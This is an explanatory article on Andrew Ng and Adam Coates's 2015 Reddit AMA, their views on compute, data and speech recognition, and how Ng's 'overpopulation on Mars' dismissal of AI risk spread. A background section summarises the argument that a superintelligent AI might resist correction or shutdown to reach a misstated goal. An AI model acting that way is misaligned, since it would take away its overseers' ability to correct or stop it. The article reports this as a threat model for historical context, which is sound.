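# Andrew Ng and Adam Coates's Reddit AMA of April 2015 and the "Overpopulation on Mars" Remark

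## Who were Ng and Coates, and what was being said about AI in early 2015?

On 14 April 2015 Andrew Ng and Adam Coates, AI researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu, answered questions from users of Reddit's machine learning forum. Ng was Baidu's chief scientist, and Coates ran its AI laboratory in Silicon Valley. The session was an AMA ("Ask me anything"), in which a guest opens a Reddit thread, users post questions, and the guest answers as many as he likes. In those months Ng was also becoming one of the best-known critics of the fear that AI might destroy humanity. He was telling interviewers that worrying about evil AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and the line became a standard citation for people who think the danger is negligible or too remote to deserve work now.

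This account of the session relies on reports published soon after it. The fuller English report is *Key Takeaways from Andrew Ng and Adam Coates AMA on Reddit* (2015), which Analytics Vidhya, a data science training site, published ten days after the session. It quotes at length but treats the answers as joint, so readers cannot always tell which man wrote what. A Chinese report from mid-May, Zhang's *百度吴恩达:深度学习的前沿正转向高性能计算* (张, 2015), mostly paraphrases. Data Science Weekly's *Issue 73* (2015), a newsletter dated 16 April, the week of the AMA, listed the session first among its editor's picks.

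### Two careers

Ng, who was 38 at the time, grew up in Hong Kong and Singapore and earned degrees at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Berkeley. In 2002 he joined the Stanford faculty, where he researched machine learning and robotics. In 2011 he helped set up a project inside Google, soon known as Google Brain, to find out what very large neural networks could do. Google invested heavily in the technique because of the project's results. Baidu (2014) announced on 16 May 2014 that it had hired him as chief scientist, in charge of two research labs in Beijing and a new one in Sunnyvale, California.

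Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years on the new lab and a development office on the same floor, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). Ng wanted 70 researchers and engineers there by the end of 2015. He and Coates said in the AMA that the lab had about 40, a figure that also appears in Analytics Vidhya's *Get Knowledge from Best Ever Data Science Discussions on Reddit* (2016). One of them was Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) lists him as a research scientist at the lab in March and April 2015.

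Coates came to AI through remote-controlled helicopters, which he had built and flown at high school in California. As a Stanford student in 2002, he started talking to Ng, who was using them in a project, and the two worked together from then on. The publication list on Coates's Stanford page includes a 2004 paper with Ng on a helicopter that learned to fly upside down, and a dozen or more later joint papers on robots, image recognition and neural networks. His doctoral thesis, finished in 2012, was about getting software to find useful patterns in data without human guidance. In 2013 he led a Stanford team that roughly matched the Google Brain system for about $20,000, a fiftieth of the cost, using off-the-shelf graphics chips. Coates was a postdoctoral researcher in Ng's lab when Ng left for Baidu, and he moved to Baidu too.

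Ng and Coates owed their welcome on Reddit mainly to an online course. In the autumn of 2011, Stanford put three computing classes online for free, including Ng's introduction to machine learning. *Origins of the Modern MOOC (xMOOC)* puts the sign-ups at about 100,000 or more for each. (A MOOC is a massive open online course.) Students watched lectures, did homework that a computer marked, and earned a statement of accomplishment if they passed. The next year, Ng and his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller founded Coursera, a company that offers university courses online, and the machine learning class became its first course. Higher Ed Dive reported that more than 1.7 million people had enrolled in the class by 2018.

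Ng had probably taught machine learning to many of the forum's users. Analytics Vidhya describes a thread full of thanks for his course, and three of the eight headings in its write-up concern how to study machine learning or get a job in it: how to start, whether one needs a PhD, and what to do after finishing Ng's class. The forum had also hosted AMAs with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber, all pioneers of neural networks, in the previous year and a half.

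### What the technology was

In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from data instead of following rules written by a person. Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer is made of simple units that add up signals from the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and pass the results upwards. In a network that processes photographs, units near the bottom typically come to respond to edges, those further up to shapes such as an ear or a wheel, and those at the top to whole objects. Engineers don't design these intermediate features, which emerge during training as a procedure gradually adjusts the weights of millions or billions of connections.

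Supervised and unsupervised learning differ in what guides the adjustment. In supervised learning, every example comes with the right answer. To teach a network to spot cats, people first go through thousands of pictures and mark those that contain cats. The training procedure then compares the network's guess for each picture with the label and shifts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely next time. This works well, but labelling is slow and expensive, and children learn to recognise a kitten without seeing 50,000 labelled pictures.

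Unsupervised learning uses no labels. In Ng's own famous example, the Google Brain team built a network with a billion connections, ran it on 1,000 computers with 16 processors each, and fed it ten million images from YouTube videos. Without being told what a cat was, the network learned to recognise cats, along with human faces and other objects, because these patterns kept appearing. MIT Technology Review reported in 2014 that Ng and Coates had a key goal for the Baidu lab of developing software that could learn on its own in this way.

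That was a hope, though, and the products relied on labelled data. LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory, held his own AMA on 15 May 2014. In *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, a selection published by the machine learning blog FastML, he credited the recent successes in images and speech to purely supervised training, made possible by bigger datasets and faster chips. He added that everyone agreed the future lay in unsupervised learning, but few believed anyone had found a good way to do it.

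By the spring of 2015, deep learning was the leading method for turning speech into text, including at Baidu, and it was taking over the recognition of objects in images. Baidu's translation app could name a photographed object in English, aloud and in writing. In his AMA of March 2015, Schmidhuber listed recent results in translating English into French, reading Arabic handwriting, and captioning pictures and videos. He put the largest networks of his favourite type at around a billion connections and the human brain at perhaps a thousand trillion. Systems still lacked the abilities that LeCun listed as coming next, which were understanding language, understanding video, and planning and control, for instance in robots. Each system did one job, usually after seeing an enormous number of examples. People who built these systems found it hard to see them as a threat to civilisation.

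### The alarm of 2014 and 2015

The public argument was about a different kind of AI, one that would be far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom treated such a system as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or another irreversible global catastrophe.

The argument is that a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. People will probably state a system's goal imperfectly, because human wishes are hard to write down. If the system is weak, its owners can switch it off and try again. A system much cleverer than its owners may find ways to reach the stated goal that they never foresaw and would hate. It also has a reason to stop them from correcting it or switching it off, since it could not then reach its goal. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the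 Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, located the danger in deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", and complained that the media kept misdescribing it as a matter of spontaneous malevolence. Dafoe is a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) described the effect of Bostrom's book as outsized and, some would say, fear-mongering. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and advised being "super careful with AI". The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate while humans were limited by slow biological evolution.

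At the end of January 2015, a user asked Bill Gates in his own AMA how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints his full answer, which was more measured than the headlines it produced. He wrote that machines would at first do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, and that this should be a good thing if society managed it well. The worry would come "a few decades after that". He agreed with Musk and did not "understand why some people are not concerned". Gates thought a danger some decades off was reason enough for concern, but the sceptics did not accept this.

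On 11 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a Massachusetts group that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter. It had over 70 signatures at the time, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The text may seem surprisingly mild to readers who know it only from press coverage. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mentions huge benefits, ending disease and poverty, and avoiding "potential pitfalls". It calls for research on what is now called alignment, stating that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", though a longer document attached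 to it raises the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems as one research question among many.

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated the letter, kept it mild deliberately. He wanted common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people such as Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the press was giving the field a bad name. Both camps signed, and the list of prominent signatories includes Bostrom, Hawking and Musk as well as Etzioni, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio. A signature is therefore poor evidence that the signer expected a catastrophe. Ng, Coates and Schmidhuber are not on that list, but it is only a selection from thousands of names, so their absence is also weak evidence of their views.

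### What the researchers thought

In earlier AMAs on the machine learning forum, the people who build AI disagreed with one another. That makes it hard to believe the story newspapers often told, of famous outsiders against the people who build AI.

A user asked LeCun in May 2014 about "Friendly AI", the effort led by the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to work out in advance how to give a powerful AI safe goals. LeCun replied that the field was still "very, very far" from machines intelligent enough to be an existential risk, and so had time to think about how to deal with it. But he also called it "a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had with biotechnology and nuclear technology. Elsewhere in the session he said that AI would arrive gradually and disrupt society about as much as indoor plumbing, vaccines or the car had.

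Schmidhuber, who worked in Switzerland and whose group had invented a network design then spreading through the industry's speech and translation systems, held almost the reverse views. He expected small portable computers to roughly match the power of a human brain by about 2035, if chips kept improving at their usual rate. Asked about the threat from superintelligence, he guessed that there was "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans". He was still cheerful about the prospect. In the answers collected in FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he argued that creatures are mainly interested in their own kind, as scientists are in scientists and goats are in goats. He thought very clever AIs would care about other AIs and move out to the asteroid belt, where there is far more material and sunlight than on Earth. He added that humans are much smarter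 than ants and have not exterminated them, "except for the few that invade our homes".

That exception is awkward for Schmidhuber. People rarely set out to harm ants, but they do not reroute a motorway around a nest, and Bostrom was worried about this kind of indifference. Schmidhuber seems to have partly recognised the problem. In another answer, reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he called Russell's concerns reasonable and discussed how one might set a self-improving program on the right path at the start. He suggested a program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change serves its original goal. But he noted that other people could start such programs with other goals, and that the programs would compete.

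A May 2015 essay on the blog *Slate Star Codex* replied to articles that kept quoting the same few doubters, especially Ng and LeCun. It lists researchers of comparable standing who took the risk seriously. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and thought the risks would start to matter in practice after that. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on learning by trial and error, saw a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of his audience. David McAllester, a professor in Chicago, thought nobody could predict the date and considered that uncertainty a reason for prudence. The essay also cites a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. I would treat those figures with caution because, as the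 essay acknowledges, people who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to reply.

Slate Star Codex observed that the doubters kept arguing that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path there, and that banning AI research would be idiotic. The leading worriers accepted both points. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone should start work on the problem while it was still far away. Ng thought they shouldn't. In a February 2015 interview, available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't "see any realistic path from the stuff we work on" to machines of that kind.

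## What did Ng and Coates say about where deep learning was going?

Ng and Coates expected computing power and data to drive deep learning, and most of their technical answers follow from that. Both reports of the session are selective, and neither mentions evil AI or Mars. Analytics Vidhya left out the users' questions. Zhang, writing for the technology site InfoQ, credited nearly every view to Ng and is the only source for the answers on theory, probabilistic models and learning without labels. Zhang's account of those answers may be imprecise, because it is looser than Analytics Vidhya's English text where the two overlap. In the English text, the speaker said data had overtaken hand-engineering in computer vision and predicted the same for speech and language, but Zhang wrote in Chinese that it had already happened in all three.

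### Computing power and data

According to the answer that Analytics Vidhya quotes, the frontier of deep learning was moving to high-performance computing (HPC), the supercomputing methods that let many fast processors work on one calculation over very fast links. Zhang adds that Ng did not think researchers should wait for computers to improve. Ng attributed much of his and Coates's success to going out and getting more computing power, and he listed the steps.

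The first came in 2008, when Ng started what he believed was the first deep learning project on graphics processors (GPUs) using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. A GPU's many small cores do the same arithmetic on different numbers at once, which suits neural networks well. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported training up to 70 times faster than on an ordinary two-core processor. Training a network with 100 million adjustable weights took about a day instead of several weeks. The recent networks of the same kind they listed for comparison had fewer than four million weights.

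The next step, at Google in 2011, relied on sheer computing power. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012) reported in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* that training the network that learned to recognise cats took a thousand machines three days. Google's software for spreading a network over many machines also sped up training for a commercial speech recognition service, Dean (2012) reported in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*.

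Few laboratories had a thousand machines to spare, so Coates's 2013 system was designed to need far fewer. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013; COTS means "commodity off-the-shelf") explained why simply wiring many GPUs together wouldn't work. One GPU could compute the corrections to 250 million weights in milliseconds per image, but sending them to another machine over an ordinary network cable took at least eight seconds, so the GPUs would have been idle nearly all the time. The team therefore bought much faster links and gave each GPU its own region of the picture, so that it fetched only the values it needed from its neighbours. Three machines could then train networks as large as Google's. Sixteen machines, with four GPUs each, trained one with 11 billion weights, 6.5 times the size of Google's largest.

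At Baidu, Ng and Coates were building the next generation of deep learning systems. *HPC Opportunities in Deep Learning*, the abstract of a talk about the lab's work, mentions training a single model on 128 GPUs.

Ng and Coates were interested in faster experiments as well as bigger networks. A user apparently asked about their 2011 research on single-layer networks. They replied that they had chosen these partly because they could test ideas on them quickly, and that better tools now let them explore deep networks at a similar pace. Faster experiments helped researchers learn faster, a point their Baidu colleague Bryan Catanzaro also made at a supercomputing conference that November, according to insideHPC's *Bryan Catanzaro on HPC and Deep Learning at SC15* (2015).

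The forecast about scale has held up very well. In The Next Platform's *Baidu's Chief Scientist on Intersection of Supercomputing, Machine Learning*, Ng said that training one of Baidu's models took "tens of exaflops of work", or more than 10^19 arithmetic operations, and that this made supercomputing methods essential. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) used about that much computation on a test model and called the scale relatively small. They combined the public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times more efficient. That supports the other half of Ng's formula, data, though the gain came from newer and better-filtered collections and Ng had talked mainly about quantity.

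He left out algorithms. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The reason, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), is that companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, for generating training data and for later stages of training. Ng and Coates made a similar point about running experiments faster.

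Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expressed the idea with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. Researchers need computers to find out which of their ideas work. Davidson (2026) pointed out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, so no one can cleanly divide the credit between chips and ideas. Ng was right about what the field would need, but someone who had heard only Ng's formula would have expected too little from new methods.

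Ng and Coates said that supercomputing and huge datasets were easier to get inside a company. They hoped governments would pay for universities to have them too.

### Learned features

Ng and Coates thought specialist expertise was losing its value as programs learned more from data. In older speech recognition systems, specialists supplied most of the knowledge. They split words into phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), compiled pronunciation dictionaries, and built separate components to cope with background noise and unfamiliar voices. In Ng and Coates's view, the winning approach was increasingly to write a learning algorithm with modest knowledge of the subject, then "give it a ton of data", though the speaker conceded that he was probably over-simplifying a bit.

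The lab's own evidence was Deep Speech, a system it had presented four months earlier. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, a team that included both Ng and Coates, dispensed with phonemes entirely. The network takes in a spectrogram, a record of how much energy a sound has at each pitch from moment to moment, and puts out a probability for each letter of the alphabet at each moment. Its spelling was phonetic and sometimes comic. It rendered "are there any tickets for the game" as "arther n tickets for the game". To repair such mistakes, the system searched for the text *c* that gave the highest value of

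log P(*c* | sound) + α log P(*c* as English) + β × (number of words in *c*)

where a separate language model supplied the second probability and the team tuned α and β by trial.

Baidu collected 5,000 hours of people reading aloud, from 9,600 speakers, and mixed in noise from online videos to imitate cafeterias and car journeys. People raise their voices and change their intonation in noisy places, so the team played noise through the speakers' headphones as they read. The team added new noise on each pass through the recordings, so the network trained on more than 100,000 hours of different audio.

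Hannun and colleagues tested the system on a standard set of telephone conversations, measuring the percentage of words it got wrong. Trained on only 300 hours of speech, it got 25.9% wrong, compared with 18.4% for the best older system. With 2,300 hours, and four slightly larger networks averaged together, the error fell to 16.0%, the best published result. Learned features needed plentiful data to beat expert engineering, which is what Ng and Coates were telling Reddit.

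The noise result was more striking, but the evidence for it is weaker. Deep Speech got 19.1% of words wrong, while Google's system, the best of four commercial ones, got 30.5% wrong. But Baidu had made the test itself, with ten speakers, and scored only the 82 noisy recordings for which every system returned an answer. Deep Speech and Google's system had nearly the same error rate on clean recordings.

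The prediction for speech came true within the year. *Deep Speech 2 (2015)* described English and Mandarin recognisers built with "essentially no expert knowledge of the languages". Language took longer, but the result was more complete. Today's chatbots learn grammar, facts and style from text, without rules written by linguists. People still judge which text to keep, and Patel and Han's figures suggest how much that matters.

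### Simple recurrent networks

Speech unfolds in time, so a recogniser needs some memory of what it has just heard. A recurrent neural network (RNN) gets this by passing its own state forward. At each moment *t* it computes

h(t) = g(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b)

where x(t) is the new input, h(t−1) is the state from the moment before, W, U and b are numbers learned in training, and g is a simple function that, in Deep Speech, turns negative values into zero and caps large ones at 20. The weakness is that old information passes through the same multiplication again and again. If a signal loses a tenth of its strength at each step, about 0.003% of it is left after a hundred.

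The LSTM (long short-term memory), designed by Schmidhuber's group, deals with this by adding a protected store. At every step the network also calculates several "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the store to keep, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. The network can then retain a fact for a long time. However, this requires extra arithmetic and storage at every step, and adding more chips does little to speed it up because each step needs the result of the one before.

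Ng and Coates said a plain RNN was the better choice for Deep Speech because its simplicity let them build larger models. They were still using LSTMs at Baidu for problems where distant parts of the data depend on one another. Deep Speech itself limits recurrence to the fourth of its five hidden layers, because recurrence was the hardest part to spread across several GPUs. That layer makes one pass forwards through the recording and another backwards. The size of the advantage over LSTMs is hard to judge because the results that Hannun and colleagues tabulated do not include an LSTM version of the same system.

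The type of network Ng and Coates bet on did not last, but their reasoning held up much better. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. For each position in a sequence, it calculates how relevant the other positions are and mixes in information from them accordingly, and in training it can do this for the whole sequence at once. Transformers displaced both RNNs and LSTMs in most work on language, and then in much of speech recognition. Ng and Coates had given up a more refined memory for a network that ran well on parallel hardware, and the transformer succeeded in large part because it suited that hardware even better.

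### Learning without labels

Ng also told the forum which ideas deep learning had dropped. In its early days, Zhang reports him saying, Geoffrey Hinton had developed probabilistic methods such as the restricted Boltzmann machine. This is a network with a layer of visible units, for instance the pixels of a picture, and a layer of hidden ones. It gives every combination of visible values x and hidden values h a probability:

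P(x, h) ∝ exp(Σ x_i w_ij h_j + Σ c_i x_i + Σ b_j h_j)

Training adjusts the weights w and the biases b and c until pictures like those in the data become probable, and it needs no labels. But the right-hand side is only proportional (∝) to the probability. Getting the probability itself requires dividing by the sum of the right-hand side over all possible combinations, and even a black-and-white picture of 30 by 30 pixels has about 10^271 possible versions. Researchers avoided computing this sum by drawing random samples from the model, which was slow and complicated. In most cases, Ng said, they found that the probabilistic form gave them no advantage, and nearly everyone moved to networks that simply compute an output.

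He was describing his own path. In 2008 and 2009, Raina and colleagues sped up restricted Boltzmann machines. By 2012 and 2013, Google and Coates's Stanford team were using autoencoders, which encode a picture and try to reconstruct it without sampling. According to FastML, LeCun had made a similar point in his AMA, saying that Boltzmann machines were beautifully simple as a concept but did not scale well, and that he "totally" hated sampling.

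That verdict still holds. Language models output probabilities, but an ordinary network computes them, and the awkward sum runs over possible next words or word fragments instead of every possible text. Elaborate sampling returned in the 2020s with diffusion models, which generate images, but training them is much simpler than training a Boltzmann machine.

Dropping these methods left researchers without one of their main hopes for using unlabelled data. Ng acknowledged that most of deep learning's successes had come from supervised learning. But there was far more unlabelled data than labelled, and he saw huge room for research because nobody had yet found a suitable algorithm. He told The Next Platform that almost all of deep learning's economic and social value came from supervised learning, a limit he also cited when arguing against fears of superintelligence.

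The forecast that unlabelled data would matter is probably the best in the session. It came true through self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict hidden parts of the data. For text, this usually means predicting the next word, and the right answer is already in the text. From about 2018, researchers trained transformers this way on ever larger collections of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting models could translate, summarise and answer questions with little or no labelled data for each task.

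Ng was only half right about the missing algorithm, because Deep Speech already used a simpler, related method. The language model that corrected its spelling had learned which words tend to follow which from 220 million phrases of unlabelled web text. Hannun and colleagues used this model because such text was plentiful, the same reason Ng gave on Reddit, while their speech collections held at most about three million utterances. But the model relied only on counts of short word sequences. Predicting the next word was an old idea, and the field lacked a large network that could exploit it and the computing power to train one.

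Pretraining is also still improving. Researchers track its progress by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

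Pretraining is only the first stage, however. In the second, reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward, such as solving a science problem correctly. Kaplan stressed that the loss leaves this stage out. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, according to 机器之心, but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability, 137 to 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. People who read the two reports of the AMA in 2015 would not have anticipated this stage, because neither report mentions reinforcement learning. Perhaps no one asked about it, or the reporters left it out.

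### Theory, practice and careers

According to Zhang's account, Ng said that progress in machine learning came more and more from practical work, whereas theory had led computing fifty years earlier. Theorists had worked out that sorting *n* items takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, and Donald Knuth's early books on the theory of computing had moved the whole field forward. Theory still led computer security, where a paper revealing a flaw in a cipher could make people all over the world change their code.

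Deep learning still relies more on experiment than on theory. Nobody derived the transformer from a theory of intelligence, and the scaling laws that companies use to plan training runs are curves fitted to the results of earlier runs. To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI also fitted several curves to past scores and checked which best predicted scores it had held back.

A field that relies on experiments is easier for outsiders to enter. Five years earlier, newcomers to vision or speech had to absorb a great deal of specialist knowledge first, but Ng and Coates thought the field was now easier to learn. Ng said the work absolutely did not require a PhD, although he and Coates each had one. He considered a doctorate one great way to learn, but said many top researchers had managed without one. They advised people to master the basics, through online courses if necessary, and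 then build a portfolio of projects, starting with Kaggle competitions if they had no ideas of their own. They said Baidu hired researchers and engineers based on skills rather than degrees.

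## Where did Ng make the Mars comparison, and how did it spread?

The earliest known use of the comparison is in Ng's interview with the news site Fusion, in which he also said he saw no realistic path from his work to evil machines. Fusion's successor, Splinter, now hosts the article. Robohub, a robotics news site, linked to it on 27 February 2015, almost seven weeks before the AMA. Ng may have repeated the comparison on Reddit, but neither report of the AMA mentions it, so there is no basis for citing the session as its source.

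### The first interviews

Ng's comments on killer robots appeared in print before his Mars comparison did. The journalist Caleb Garling caught him coming off stage at a deep learning conference in San Francisco, ran out of time, and emailed him one more question, asking whether he saw AI as a potential threat. *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015), published on 2 February, includes his answer, which doesn't mention Mars. Ng wrote that fears about "evil killer robots" were overblown, putting the phrase in quotation marks as other people's language. He argued that software was becoming more intelligent, but that this did not mean it was about to become sentient. He wanted government and business leaders to talk about jobs instead, such as those of the 3.5 million American truck drivers whom self-driving cars might affect.

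Later that month, Fusion's reporter asked Ng whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years if computers kept getting faster. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and the reporter told readers that this didn't answer the question. Ng also said he didn't "work on preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars".

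Ng then said he hoped people would have colonised Mars in hundreds of years. Overpopulation might be a serious problem there by then, with pollution killing people, and someone might ask how he could fail to care about them. He answered that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said some AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to work on it.

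In this version, Ng was explaining his own choice of work, not telling other people what to worry about, and he allowed that the problem might one day be real and deadly. Shorter versions of the line tended to leave out both points.

Garling soon interviewed Ng again, this time over Skype. The earliest dated copy of Garling's *Andrew Ng* (2015) is a repost on a Spanish-language blog from 6 May, three weeks after the AMA, though the interview may have taken place earlier. Garling asked for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. Ng said a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now if people invented a technology nobody had heard of yet, but the future was so uncertain that he didn't know what would happen in five years. He said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had set foot on the planet, so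 nobody could "productively worry" about it. His wording had changed from "working" in his comments to Fusion to "worrying" here.

### From evil AI to killer robots

By March 2016, Ng's comparison included both killer robots and Mars. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng told the Structure Data conference in San Francisco: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng admitted that robots might some day be intelligent enough for people to worry about. He didn't mind if others set up a committee to study the matter, but said, "I don't want to be on it." The night before the talk, a Google program had beaten a human champion at the board game Go.

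Ng used a different phrase in a Quora answer, which HuffPost reposted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. The repost is undated, but the title places it in his years at Baidu, between May 2014 and March 2017. In it, he described the worry as being about "AI evil superintelligence". Of Ng's phrases, this is the closest to what Bostrom had written about, although Bostrom's machine doesn't need to be evil to be dangerous. Ng also went further than he had with Fusion, where he had only declined to work on the problem himself. He wrote that fears of "evil killer AI" were already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom".

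| Date | Source | The AI half | The Mars half |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 27 February 2015 | Splinter (Fusion) | "preventing AI from turning evil" | "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars" |
| By 6 May 2015 | Garling, Skype interview | "I don't worry about AI turning evil" | "I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars" |
| Undated, Baidu years | Ng, Quora answer | "Worrying about AI evil superintelligence today" | "worrying about overpopulation on the planet Mars" |
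| 9 March 2016 | Higginbotham, conference report | "Worrying about killer robots today" | "worrying about overpopulation on Mars" |

The most familiar version, "Fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", comes from none of these occasions. Max Tegmark, the physicist behind the 2015 open letter, used it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and the quotation site Quotewise reproduces the passage. Ng may have said those exact words somewhere, or an editor may have tightened what he said. Either way, the sentence is faithful to his 2016 remark except that it leaves out "today". The omission matters a little, because that word was the last trace of his concession that the worry might make sense later.

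Changing "evil AI" to "killer robots" distorted Ng's remark more, because the new phrase already had another meaning. Arms-control campaigners use it for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, began with an open letter to the United Nations in which 116 technology leaders called for a ban on such weapons. It then cited Ng as a less concerned observer.

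But Ng had been answering questions about machines becoming intelligent enough to turn on people. A weapon can kill on its own without having human-level intelligence or evil intent, and Ng's remarks in these interviews don't show what he thought of such weapons. Blumenthal and her co-authors treated him as taking a side in a dispute he hadn't addressed. Their quotation also ends with "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out", which appears in none of the four statements in the table. That is a bolder claim than the one he made to Fusion, because a person can believe that work on a problem would be unproductive now without believing that there will be enough time for it later.

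### How other people used it

Some of the first people to repeat the remark disagreed with it. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many users took AI risk seriously, quoted the Fusion passage under the title *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*. (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI", the forum's term for a powerful AI with harmful goals.) Journalists kept quoting Ng and LeCun, which prompted the *Slate Star Codex* essay in May 2015.

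The comparison then became a standard objection. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers, includes a question about whether it is too early to worry when AIs are not as smart as rats. It cites Ng's line as the case for waiting, then argues that the apparent safety may be an illusion. It also calls him "Facebook's Andrew Ng", though it was LeCun who ran Facebook's AI research. The mistake suggests that people had begun to confuse the two doubters. The FAQ takes the comparison to mean "a problem for the far future, if at all", which is more dismissive than what Ng said in the Fusion interview, where he imagined people dying.

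The line appeared most prominently in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which sorts participants in the AI debate into camps. Tegmark called Ng's sentence an eloquent statement of the "techno-skeptic position", the view that superhuman AI is so hard to build that it won't arrive for hundreds of years, so worrying about it now is silly. The praise was generous, since Tegmark belonged to a rival camp, and the timescale was accurate, since Ng had said "hundreds of years" in both 2015 interviews. But readers who knew Ng only from this sentence would miss what he said about jobs in nearly every interview where he brought up killer robots.

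Academic surveys have presented the argument as a common one, without crediting it to Ng. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, begins a long list of objections with "Too Far", the claim that superintelligent machines are hundreds if not thousands of years away. Ng gave Fusion the same range, but the entry names nobody. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, do name Ng, but for saying in the Skype interview that the "future is so uncertain". The Mars comparison appears a few paragraphs later as "a common argument", with Stuart Russell's reply but without Ng's name beside it. Both surveys oppose the sceptics. Yampolskiy thinks the danger is undeniable, and the 2023 survey sorts sceptics by their type of "mistaken thinking". Still, the inclusion of Russell's reply suggests that the comparison was heard often.

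They kept hearing it partly because the sentence fits in a headline and readers can follow it without knowing anything about neural networks. Ng also had credibility on the subject. Fusion's editors billed him as "a guy actually working on artificial intelligence", in contrast to Musk and Hawking, who were famous for other things. Musk also ran a rocket company that he had founded in the hope of settling Mars, which made the joke more pointed, whether or not Ng intended that. People who worried about AI found the line useful too, because it put the case for waiting into a dozen words and they could reply just as briefly.

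### Ng's position since 2016

Ng's message changed little for several years. Fortune (2017) summarised an onstage interview from that January in which he called the idea of evil machines silly and said that machines are bad at context. He also gave a rule of thumb that if a person can do a mental task in under a second, a computer with AI can probably take it over. He expected it to be a "long, long time" before a computer could conduct an entertaining interview before an audience. Voice chatbots could hold a fluent conversation about seven years later, though people may disagree about whether they are entertaining.

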